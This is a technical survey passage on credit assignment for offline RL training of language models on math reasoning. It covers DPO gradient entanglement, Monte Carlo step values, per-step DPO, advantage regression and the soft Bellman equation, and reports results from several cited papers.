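In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their method, OREO, on the same data, changing only the condition. One version imposed it at every token, and the other imposed it only on the whole response, to imitate DPO. The whole-response version did worse on mathematics. This fits the example above, in which constraining the parts as well as the total helps when there are few solutions per problem.

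### Wrong steps inside right solutions

Rejection sampling has a simpler problem. It copies everything in a solution that reached the right answer, including the mistakes.

Rejection sampling gives a useless line in a correct solution the same weight as the lines that solved the problem. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) includes an example. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The problem asks how much more she needs. Partway through its solution, the model writes that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but it never uses this number and goes on to calculate the right answer, 5.

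To see how much harm such lines can do, Setlur and colleagues added more of them. They sampled steps from a model fine-tuned on worked solutions and kept those that usually led to wrong answers when the model continued from them several times. They inserted these steps into solutions that still ended correctly, so every altered solution would have passed an answer checker. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had generated the steps, and it often produced more misleading steps.

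They attribute this to causal confusion, a known hazard of learning by imitation. If a bad step often precedes a good one in the training text, the model learns to write the bad step before the good one. It recovers from the bad step on the training problems but may not on new ones. Training the degraded model with a version of DPO that contrasts single steps then raised its accuracy by more than 6 percent.

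The researchers planted the steps on purpose, so the experiment establishes the mechanism but not how strong it is in ordinary data. A second result from the same paper is closer to ordinary practice. Setlur and colleagues kept the set of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of self-generated correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They attribute this to undetected bad steps, although repeating the same problems so many times could also cause some overfitting by itself.

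Rejection sampling is still a reasonable first step. In these experiments, training on the model's own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the number of problems with solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Problems arise when training uses more and more of the model's solutions to the same problems.

### When right and wrong solutions share their text

Right and wrong solutions to the same problem look alike, and an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. This limits the benefit of adding wrong solutions to the training data, which should help because a bad step that appears mostly in wrong solutions would be penalized more than it is rewarded.

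DPO neither rewards nor penalizes the opening that two paired solutions share, so that text causes no trouble. In one GSM8K problem, Beth shares 96 cookies among 16 people. Suppose both solutions start with "4 × 24 = 96", and then one divides by 16 and the other by 12. The log-ratio of the shared opening appears in both halves of the margin and cancels exactly.

The cancellation requires both solutions to open with exactly the same tokens. If the wrong solution instead opens with "There are 96 cookies, because 4 × 24 = 96", nothing cancels, and DPO raises the probability of one true statement and lowers that of another because of a later error in the wrong solution.

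Unpaired methods lack even the exact cancellation. With rewards of +1 and −1, an opening shared by one right and seven wrong solutions is pushed up once and down seven times. Subtracting the average score, here −3/4, would fix this. The right solution would then count +7/4 and each wrong one −1/4, so the pushes would add up to zero, apart from differences in length and probability.

DPO can lower the probability of text that two solutions share when that text comes after their first difference. Yuan and colleagues analysed a correct and an incorrect solution that differ in a single token in the middle. After one step of DPO, the correct solution's tokens before the difference keep their probability, the differing token becomes more likely, and the tokens after it become less likely, even though they are the same in both solutions.

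This happens because a language model responds to similar contexts in similar ways, so pushing a token's probability up or down in one context also moves it in the other. The push is stronger when the token is less likely. If the shared token has probability 0.9 after the right step and 0.7 after the wrong one, the upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.3. To the extent that the two contexts share parameters, the downward push outweighs the upward one. The proof assumes that later tokens are at least as likely after the right step as after the wrong one, which seems reasonable for mathematics but needn't always hold.

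Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement and give a general condition for it. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong solutions. A small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

The inner product ⟨$g_w$, $g_l$⟩ measures how closely the two gradients align. If their squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the log-probability of the right solution changes by −1 and that of the wrong one by −4. The margin grows by 3, so the loss falls even though the right solution has become less likely.

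They tested this account by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the mood of short messages. DPO raised the probability of the right answer when the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It lowered that probability when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lowered it further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Only the shared ending changed, so this is strong evidence that the ending caused the drop, though only on a toy problem.

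Oh and colleagues looked for the same effect in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three datasets: film reviews with a one-token verdict, conversations with replies of moderate length, and MATH solutions, which were the longest. At intervals during training, they compared the updates from preferred and dispreferred texts. These updates opposed each other far more strongly on MATH than on the other datasets, and on MATH the wrong solutions consistently had the larger gradients. The datasets differ in subject as well as length, so this comparison alone can't show that shared tokens cause the effect. Together with the GPT-2 result, though, that explanation looks sound.

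The larger gradients from wrong solutions also grow with each update, because making a wrong solution's tokens less likely makes the next update on them stronger. In a long training run with the offline policy gradient, the probabilities of right and wrong solutions both kept falling, and accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps.

When right solutions lose probability during training on mathematics, the method is moving away from the optimum it was derived from. A right solution has R = 1 and the starting value can't exceed 1, so under the trajectory-level equation its log-ratio at the optimum is never below zero. In preference training, however, a fall can be unavoidable. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio over texts from the reference policy must be negative for any policy that differs from the reference. If the reference was first fine-tuned on the preferred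 responses, as is common, those responses must lose probability on average.

### Weighting by a predicted future policy

The weight in the offline policy gradient includes p̄, the typical token probability, so a wrong solution counts for less as it becomes less likely. Oh and colleagues argue that this reduction comes too late, after the damage to shared tokens. Their method, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), replaces p̄ with a prediction of its value later in training.

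The forecast uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $h_\theta$ are the logits of the current policy and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ those of the reference, the forecast policy has the logits

$$h_\theta + \lambda\,(h_\theta - h_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The forecast extends a straight line from the reference through the current policy, and λ sets how far. If there are only two possible tokens and training has lowered the probability of one from 0.6 to 0.5, the forecast with λ = 2 is 0.31. This would cut the weight of a wrong solution full of such tokens by more than a third, although the solution's actual probability has only begun to fall. The forecast affects only the size of each update, since the direction still comes from the current policy. Every token in a solution still has the same weight.

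Linear extrapolation predicts the later policy fairly well. Oh and colleagues used it to forecast the policy at 20,000 steps, starting from a checkpoint at 5,000 steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast and the actual 20,000-step checkpoint was 0.67, compared with 12.69 between the two checkpoints.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, which range from GSM8K to the AIME.

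| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.75 | 43.56 | 29.63 |
| Rejection sampling | 40.79 | 45.73 | 28.96 |
| DPO | 47.85 | 45.58 | 29.66 |
| KTO | 46.23 | 46.36 | 29.32 |
| Offline policy gradient | 46.26 | 47.38 | 29.67 |
| The same with FPA | 51.77 | 49.39 | 30.86 |

FPA scores highest on all three models, but its 5.51-point gain on Qwen3-4B in the main table is overstated because the table compares FPA's best seed with the plain method's worst. Over three random seeds, the average gain was 4.21 points (50.93 with FPA and 46.72 without). Scores with FPA varied by about a point between seeds, so the 1.19-point gain on the Llama model, which comes from a single run, could be partly due to chance.

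The method is also undesirably sensitive to λ. On Qwen3-4B, λ = 0.5 gave 46.16, no better than leaving FPA out, and λ = 5 gave 47.40. The best setting, λ = 2, was also the best on separate validation problems, so the researchers didn't pick it using the test scores.

It is less clear why FPA works. Oh and colleagues credit mainly the damping of wrong solutions, but applying the forecast to wrong solutions alone raised the average score only from 46.26 to 47.89. Applying it to correct solutions alone lowered the score to 18.56. The probability of correct solutions was already falling, and the forecast projected a further fall, which shrank their weights when larger ones were needed. Most of the full gain appears only when the forecast is applied to both, because damping the wrong solutions keeps the probability of correct ones from falling, and the forecast can then strengthen them.

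FPA helps without using any information about which step went wrong, so part of the problem with equal credit is unstable gradients, and better step scores are not the only way to improve training. A step-level method that beats a plain equal-credit one may also owe some of its lead to steadier updates, which makes the two harder to compare.

Step labels don't remove the gradient problem either, because two versions of a step can share as much wording as two versions of a solution. On the public step-preference data mentioned earlier, the offline policy gradient averaged 44.84, and FPA raised the average to 47.27.

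### Other ways to damp wrong solutions

Giving wrong solutions less weight lowered performance when Oh and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B. Changing the reward for a wrong answer from −1 to −0.5 reduced the average score from 46.26 to 45.09, and changing it to −0.3 reduced the score to 44.27. A fixed discount weakens the useful training updates along with the harmful ones.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy gave a better average score, 48.41. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the direction that penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to text the reference would write, which they could estimate from the stored solutions. GSM8K accuracy dropped from 86.80 to 76.61, about the same as the untrained model's, while accuracy on the harder benchmarks improved.

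SimPER, a preference method from 2025, compares the typical token probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred texts and needs no reference model. Oh and colleagues prove that on pairs of right and wrong solutions its gradient is identical to the offline policy gradient, so it has the same brake, with the same delay.

A\*-PO, also from 2025, returns to the trajectory-level equation. It estimates the starting value from several sampled solutions, then trains the policy by least squares to make β times the log-ratio equal to the reward minus that value. Unlike DPO, this gives wrong solutions a finite target, and training stops lowering their probability once they reach it. But the target can be far below the original probability. With the settings in Oh and colleagues' offline version, if the model solves a problem half the time, a 500-token wrong solution reaches its target only when its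 typical token probability has fallen to about a quarter of the original. That version averaged 44.82 on Qwen3-4B.

Directly protecting correct solutions evidently isn't enough to fix DPO. Two older variants try this. One adds the rejection-sampling loss to DPO's loss, and the other adds a penalty when a correct solution becomes less likely than under the reference model. On Qwen3-4B they averaged 45.30 and 44.94, both below plain DPO, and on the Llama model the second fell to 25.04, well below the starting score.

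Yuan and colleagues propose weighting the two gradients so that their lengths match. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, the right solution's gradient would count 1.5 times as much as the wrong one's. The right solution would then change by +1 and the wrong one by −1.5. This weighting guarantees that neither solution moves in the wrong direction, at least for small steps on a single pair. They also propose learning a mask that confines the loss to a few tokens, ideally those where the right and wrong solutions diverge, which gives up equal credit.

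## Scoring each step by sampling new endings

To find out whether a step helped, a researcher can have the model finish the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, then compare the success rates. Each continuation is called a Monte Carlo rollout. The method works without a value network or a theory of good reasoning, but it requires a great many samples.

### The estimate and its error

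Suppose the model writes $N$ endings from a partial solution $s$, and $K$ of them reach the right answer. The estimated value and its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation from the true value) are

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V(s)\,(1-V(s))}{N}}$$

When a step's true value is 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.18 with 8 endings and 0.11 with 20. Halving the standard error takes four times as many endings.

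A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so the errors in both affect it. When both values are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.25 with 8 endings at each point and 0.16 with 20. Reducing it to 0.05, so that an advantage of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero, takes 200 endings at each point.

In the four-step example from the first section, eight endings are easily enough to detect the arithmetic slip, whose credit is −0.8 with a standard error of 0.15. They are barely enough to detect the benefit of finding the method, whose credit is +0.4 with a standard error of 0.21. Copying out the quantities should get zero credit, but it could easily get +0.25 or −0.25 by chance. Most steps in real solutions also deserve credit close to zero, so most credits estimated from a small sample are noise. Errors in neighbouring steps are also linked. If the estimated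 success rate after step 2 is too high, step 2 gets too much credit and step 3 gets too little.

Rounding $K/N$ to a correct-or-incorrect label makes things worse. Researchers who train models to grade steps often label a step correct if at least one ending succeeds, as *SCAN* (2025) and *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) both do. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats $K$ as a binomial count, so the chance of a "correct" label is $1-(1-V)^N$. The model still recovers from the arithmetic slip one time in ten, so the slip is labeled correct 57 percent of the time with 8 endings and 88 percent of the time with 20. More sampling therefore makes this label less useful for finding the error. Keeping the fraction $K/N$ avoids the problem.

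### What it costs

Scoring 1,000 solutions of 8 steps with 20 endings per point takes 160,000 samples. Endings are sampled from the prompt and after each of the first seven steps, since the value after the last step is just the recorded outcome. The endings average 4.5 steps, so generating them takes as much compute as generating 90,000 complete solutions, or 90 times as much as the original data. The same procedure needs about 24 million endings for ten solutions to every GSM8K and MATH training problem.

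The computation required grows roughly with the square of a solution's length, since a solution with twice as many steps has twice as many cutting points and endings that are twice as long. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write that the approach takes a prohibitive amount of computation for modern reasoning models, whose attempts can run to hundreds of steps. Scoring only the opening steps wouldn't help much. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for the first error in failed attempts, more than 60 percent of these errors came after the fiftieth step.

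The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a more selective way to sample. A search estimates the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text. If the two estimates are close, it leaves that stretch alone. Otherwise it cuts the stretch in half and repeats, until it has isolated single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. In a 500-token solution with one decisive token, this takes about 11 estimates instead of 500. The search can miss decisive tokens whose effects cancel out, such as a rise of 0.4 followed by a fall of 0.4. The Phi-4 team also skipped problems that the model solved less than 20 or more than 80 percent of the time, where decisive tokens are rare.

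### Whether this is still offline

Strictly speaking, offline learning does not allow sampling new endings. Researchers usually call these methods offline anyway, because a frozen model does all the sampling before training starts. Lu and colleagues describe offline training as two phases in sequence, and sampling new endings only lengthens the first. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) openly uses "offline RL" in this broad sense.

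The distinction matters to a team that has old solutions but not the model that wrote them. The team can sample endings only from another model, so the values describe that model's chances of reaching a correct answer. Several of the methods below also repeat the whole cycle two or three times, sampling from the updated policy each time, which brings them closer to online training.

### Per-step DPO

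Setlur and colleagues used sampled endings to decide where to cut off a wrong solution. They fine-tuned a model on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had it write eight wrong solutions to each problem. They estimated the value after each step of a wrong solution and deleted everything after the first step with the lowest estimate. They then paired the shortened wrong solution with a complete right one for DPO, using the fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

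The last step of a wrong solution always has a value of zero, since nothing can follow it, so the lowest estimate is always zero. The rule therefore picks the first step from which no sampled ending succeeded, which may come well after the first mistake. In the four-step example, the slip is in step 3, and the natural place to cut is right after it. With 20 endings, however, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one recovers from the slip, which moves the cut to after step 4. The whole solution is then kept, and the pair is an ordinary DPO pair.

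The endings in this method come from a best-of-5 policy. The model writes five endings, and the attempt counts as a success if any of them is right. A chance of success $p$ becomes $1-(1-p)^5$, which changes the credits considerably:

| Step | Chance after, one ending | Chance after, best of 5 | Credit, one ending | Credit, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies the quantities | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
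| 2. Finds the method | 0.9 | 1.00 | +0.4 | +0.03 |
| 3. Slips in the arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.41 | −0.8 | −0.59 |
| 4. Reports the wrong total | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.41 |

Setlur and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. Most values move close to 1, where chance variation is small, and in principle the training can improve on a policy that is already better than the starting model. The first reason holds only where the model succeeds fairly often. After the slip, best-of-5 raises the value from 0.1 to 0.41, which makes each trial noisier, and each trial also requires five endings.

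### The theorem and the pairs it needs

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on a particular kind of pair is equivalent to advantage-weighted training, which copies every step but copies the good ones harder. The two texts in a pair must share the same opening steps and differ in the next one. The fine-tuned model supplies the worse next step, and the better one comes from a distribution that favours steps with a higher advantage than the worse one, through the logistic function σ. With such pairs, DPO has the same optimal policy as

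$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A(y_i)/\beta}\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th step and $A(y_i)$ its advantage.

The shared opening cancels in DPO's margin, leaving only the log-ratios of the two next steps. If one step is preferred to another with probability σ(difference in advantage), the loss is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in advantages. The policy that minimises the loss is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{A/\beta}$, and it also maximises the weighted objective. For example, if two equally likely next steps lead to success 90 and 10 percent of the time, their advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. With β = 0.5, the trained policy would choose the better step 83 percent of the time.

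The practical algorithm contrasts a full correct solution with a truncated wrong one instead of building these pairs. The two solutions usually diverge within the first few words, so little cancels, and DPO lowers the probability of every step of the wrong solution up to the cut, including the sound ones. In the four-step example, a cut after step 3 would still penalise finding the method. The cut spares only the text after the point where the solution can no longer recover. Setlur and colleagues present the algorithm as an approximation to the theorem, but the theorem doesn't show how good the approximation is.

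### Eight times the data

With this approximation, per-step DPO improved on ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, for both DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, and kept improving as the number of problems grew. Ordinary fine-tuning would need about eight times as many synthetic problems to reach the same test error, and twice as many to match rejection sampling.

The eightfold factor corresponds to a modest drop in error, because error in these experiments fell slowly with the number of synthetic problems $D$, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. On those curves, eight times the data lowers the error by 27 percent on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH, so a model that got 60 percent of MATH problems wrong would still get 54 percent wrong. The factor also counts only problems from GPT-4 and Gemini, and leaves out the compute used to sample the endings.

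Setlur and colleagues found that standard DPO, with randomly paired right and wrong solutions, did not improve on the fine-tuned model. Tuning β did not fully prevent the model from getting worse. Pairing the solutions whose wording differed most helped somewhat, but less than per-step DPO did. They conclude that random pairs imply the wrong advantages. That is plausible, but random pairing doesn't always fail. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, plain DPO produced gains at a well-chosen learning rate.

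A fuller version of per-step DPO also looks for low-value steps in correct solutions and uses the solution up to that step as the dispreferred text. This addition lowered the error on MATH at every dataset size, which suggests that misleading steps in correct solutions are worth finding.

But sampling can't find every such step. If the model writes a misleading step in most of its endings and still gets the training problem right, the step scores well and training reinforces it. Setlur and colleagues saw a version of this on a toy problem in which the model had to trace a path through a star-shaped graph, where the only hard choice is the first node after the centre. Per-step DPO worked when it started from a lightly trained model, but gained nothing when it started from one that had memorised the training graphs, because the memorised choice already had a high value. This is a good reason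 to stop the initial fine-tuning early when planning to use these methods.

### Pairs that share a beginning

Other methods come closer to the pairing in the theorem. Step-DPO compares two next steps after a correct opening, one of which is the first error in a wrong solution. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) still uses such step-level preferences in its first training stage. Some of these pairs don't come from sampled endings. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Step-DPO relies on a stronger language model to tell good steps from bad, while a tree-search variant uses the model's own evaluations.

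Phi-4's pairs are the closest match. Each pair consists of a shared opening and two alternatives for the next token, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The first of Phi-4's two rounds of DPO used about 77,000 such pairs for mathematics, along with others for multiple-choice questions and code.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* illustrates the need for such pairs with a correct GPT-4o solution to a MATH problem, in which each token is coloured by the success rate over 529 endings sampled after it. The chance of success began at 0.31. The word "negative" raised it sharply, and the token "(a" then lowered it again. Because "(a" had a probability of only 0.12, DPO on whole solutions would have strongly reinforced it, even though it made a correct answer less likely.

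Decisive tokens often aren't mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could validly cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn, but it was more likely to reach the correct answer after cross-multiplying.

### Training towards the advantage itself

Preference pairs record which step is better and throw away by how much. Two methods keep the number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, introduced Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization, which minimises

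$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\hat A(s,a)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}\right)^2\right]$$

where the action $a$ is one line of a solution. Each line gets its own target, and training moves its log-ratio towards that target from either side. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, the version in the NeurIPS proceedings, contrast it with the uniform credit of DPO and GRPO. (The acronym also belongs to an unrelated online method.)

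To get the advantages, Liu and colleagues had the starting model write 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and kept 6 per problem, with right and wrong answers as balanced as possible. They sampled 16 endings after each line and trained a critic to predict the fraction that succeeded. The first lines of those endings also served as alternative next steps. Each alternative had only one sampled ending, so its measured success rate could only be 0 or 1. They therefore used the critic to score the alternatives, and calculated each one's advantage as its score minus the average score of the alternatives.

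Because the critic makes errors too, Liu and colleagues dropped every partial solution whose best and worst next steps differed by less than 0.1. The remaining targets are still extreme. At β = 0.02, one of the two settings they used, an advantage of 0.1 gives a target log-ratio of 5. That means making the line 148 times as likely, which is impossible if its probability starts above 0.7 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that the targets generally don't add up to a valid set of probabilities. The targets serve more to indicate whether a line should become more or less likely than to set the probability it should reach.

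Accuracy on the MATH test set rose for all seven models, by 0.95 to 7.60 points. OpenO1-Llama-8B gained the most, from 52.73 to 60.33, and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, gained the least. Results on other mathematics benchmarks were mostly positive, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 2.94 points on one of them. Two features of the experiment make it hard to tell what caused the gains. The main tables compare each model only with its own starting point, so they don't show whether DPO on the same solutions would have done as well. Every mathematics critic also began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which solves 83 percent of MATH and is much stronger than several of the models it was scoring.

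Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, ran the missing comparison with a nearly identical loss:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} - \left(\hat V(s') + r(s,a) - \hat V(s)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the partial solution after the step. The bracket after the minus sign is the advantage, so the two losses differ only by a factor of β² and in how they estimate the advantage. The values come from Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions and samples more from branches that look promising. The search ran for up to 80 iterations per problem, with at most five next steps at each point and a depth of eight. Zhang and colleagues took four right and four wrong solutions from each tree and did this for three rounds of 10,000 problems each. In the first round, every method in the table used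 the same trees for training.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B: GSM8K | MATH | Llama-3-70B: GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.6 | 22.5 | 81.4 | 44.4 | 85.4 | 34.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.6 | 23.4 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 86.3 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 75.3 | 22.3 | 82.1 | 46.0 | 82.7 | 32.6 |
| KTO | 76.0 | 24.1 | 83.0 | 44.0 | 86.5 | 35.8 |
| Step-DPO | 76.6 | 23.3 | 82.0 | 45.7 | 87.7 | 36.7 |
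| Direct Value Optimization | 80.6 | 26.5 | 85.2 | 47.6 | 90.7 | 40.3 |

Direct Value Optimization scores highest in every column, 1.6 to 4.0 points above the next best method. In the EMNLP version, which covers more tasks, Zhang and colleagues report a margin of 4 to 6 percent over offline preference methods and describe the results as competitive with online GRPO.

The most informative result comes from a side experiment on Llama-3-8B, in which Zhang and colleagues applied the squared-error loss to whole solutions, without step scores. This did worse than the step-level version but better than DPO, so part of the step-level version's lead over DPO comes from the loss and the rest from scoring steps. Step-DPO's results also suggest this, since it uses step-level information but barely beats plain DPO on one of the two smaller models and is slightly behind on the other, DeepSeek-Math. During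 training, the probability of correct solutions rose with the squared-error loss but fell with DPO.

*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends this family of losses and identifies a weakness in Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization. It proves that β times the log-ratio equals the policy's own soft advantage at every step only when the policy is optimal. Liu and colleagues use the reference policy's advantage instead, which Do and colleagues argue doesn't guarantee improvement in general. Liu and colleagues do prove that their solution improves on the reference policy unless that policy is already optimal, but they assume exact advantages and training data that cover every possible step after every possible opening. No stored dataset of text comes close to that coverage, so the objection seems fair.

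The remedy in *Advantage Matching* is to give up step-level credit and treat the whole solution as one action, whose advantage can be estimated from a group of samples without a critic. The method learns mainly from freshly sampled solutions, and its purely offline part imitates expert solutions.

### Pairs, weights or squared errors

An invented example makes the three ways of using step scores easier to compare. Suppose a partial solution has three equally likely next steps, A, B and C, and β is 0.5.

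| Next step | Value after it | Advantage | As preference pairs | As a weight, $e^{A/\beta}$ | As a target for the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | beats B and C | 1.82 | +0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.1 | beats C | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | beats neither | 0.67 | −0.4 |

Pairs are the least sensitive to the exact numbers, since an error matters only if it reverses the order, which happens often when the values are close. With 20 endings each, B and C would come out in the wrong order about one time in five, and DPO would then train on that pair just as it does on A against C. Pairs therefore work best when a team keeps only those with large gaps, as the Phi-4 search does.

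Advantage weights are always positive, so training copies even the worst step, C, with about a third of the weight it gives A. C becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Positive weights avoid the runaway gradients that wrong solutions cause in DPO, but bad steps become less likely slowly, and only if the data contain better steps to copy.

Squared-error regression lowers C's probability directly, from 33 to 22 percent, where it reaches a fixed point and stops. However, any error in the scores is divided by β and added to the targets. An error of 0.16 in an advantage shifts the target by 0.3 when β is 0.5, but by 8 when β is 0.02. A small β therefore requires a good critic or a great many sampled endings. Zhang and colleagues found that β = 0.1 worked best for them, and that accuracy dropped noticeably when they cut the search short and the values became less accurate.

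Regression looks like the best default on the available evidence, but the team that proposed it ran the direct comparison and didn't include advantage weighting.

### Whose endings?

A step's value depends on which model finishes the solution, so the value alone can't show whether the step is right. *SCAN* traces much of the noise in step labels to this dependence. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that models that check their own work inflate the scores, because they often catch an error later, which makes the faulty step look harmless. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports findings that a step's correctness and its value may be unrelated.

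This is a serious problem for someone building a grader of mathematical reasoning. *SCAN* cleans the labels, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* corrects for self-checking and refines the labels beyond what one fixed model provides.

This is much less of a problem when training the model that wrote the endings. The aim is to make that model succeed more often, so its own chance of success is the right thing to measure. In the Phi-4 algebra example, for example, both routes were valid, and a perfect grader would have had no reason to prefer the one that suited the model. Liu and colleagues similarly insist that their critic is a value function and shouldn't be used to reward correct steps. Using its score as a reward at every step would change the objective and could teach the model to add steps to collect more reward.

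This defence weakens as training moves the policy away from the starting model, so the usual remedy is to sample again. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one model's MATH score rose from 41.90 to 46.88 after the first round, then to 50.54 after a second round that sampled from the improved policy.

Another option is to have a stronger policy write the endings. Setlur and colleagues treat this as a design choice, and best-of-5 sampling and tree search are both ways to do it. A weak model that tries a clever substitution may fail to finish the solution nearly every time, so values estimated from its own endings would teach it to avoid substitutions permanently. But values estimated from a strong model's endings would teach the weak model to make substitutions that it can't finish.

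On very hard problems, the model's own endings provide almost no information about which step went wrong. Yang and colleagues took 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and located the first error in a wrong solution to each. Endings sampled from just before the error succeeded 0.0726 percent of the time, compared with 0.0713 percent for endings sampled from just after it. By this measure the error made almost no difference, because the model nearly always failed even when it started before the error.

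Their alternative is to show the model a reference solution and ask it to find the first error in its own attempt and replace that step with a better one. Continuing from the replacement step raised the success rate to 1.56 percent and the number of problems with at least one success from 29 to 80. Much of this improvement came from the reference solution, since the success rate was only 0.17 percent when the model proposed replacements without one. Supervised training on the correct steps before the error plus the new step, followed by online reinforcement learning, together improved accuracy by nearly 14 percent on a benchmark of olympiad problems.

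## Learning step values with the soft Bellman equation

Sampling new endings after every step takes far more compute than collecting the original solutions. Training a network to predict values from the outcomes already in the dataset takes much less compute. Each stored solution supplies hundreds of partial solutions with a known ending, and the network can apply what it learns on one problem to similar steps in another. Several offline methods train such a network alongside the policy and link the two through an equation that the best policy satisfies at every token.

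### Deriving the equation

When a token $a$ extends the text from state $s$ to state $s'$, the soft Bellman equation is

$$V(s) - V(s') = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}$$

Here V is the soft value under the best policy, r is the reward, and the final term is this token's share of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Rearranging the equation gives the per-token condition behind DPO. If a token in the middle of a solution raises the value by 0.2, β times its log-ratio must also be 0.2.

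The equation comes from a small optimisation problem at each state. Let $q(a) = r + V(s')$ be the worth of choosing token $a$. The best policy picks the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[q(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}\right]$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't help. This is only possible if the bracket has the same value for every token. The sum is then an average of identical numbers, so that number is V(s). Writing r + V(s') for q(a) gives the soft Bellman equation. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, it also follows that

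$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}$$

As β shrinks, this formula approaches the largest q(a), which gives the ordinary Bellman equation for a policy that can freely choose the best token. The equation is called "soft" because the formula is a smoothed maximum.

Wang and colleagues also state the converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and token, both are optimal. The value after the last token is zero, so the equation determines the value one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. A training method can therefore search for the optimal policy by reducing the errors in the equation.

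### Two last steps and two openings

Suppose a solution has reached a state s with two possible last steps, and the reference policy takes each half the time. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, and β is 0.5. The value of the state is

$$V(s) = 0.5\,\log\left(0.5\,e^{1/0.5} + 0.5\,e^{0}\right) \approx 0.717$$

| Last step | Reward r | Reference probability | Optimal probability | β × log-ratio | r − β × log-ratio |
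|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.881 | +0.283 | 0.717 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.119 | −0.717 | 0.717 |

Nothing follows the last step, so V(s') is zero and the equation requires the final column to equal V(s) in both rows, which it does. The average under the optimal policy also equals V(s). The policy succeeds 88.1 percent of the time and incurs an average penalty of 0.164, and 0.881 − 0.164 = 0.717.

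Suppose the solution first opens with either "Let x be the number of cards" or "Let n be the number of cards". Each opening again has reference probability 0.5 and leads to a state like s, with value 0.717, so the value before the opening is also 0.717. Since the value doesn't change and there is no reward yet, the log-ratio is zero. The optimal policy therefore still uses each letter half the time, and the opening earns no credit.

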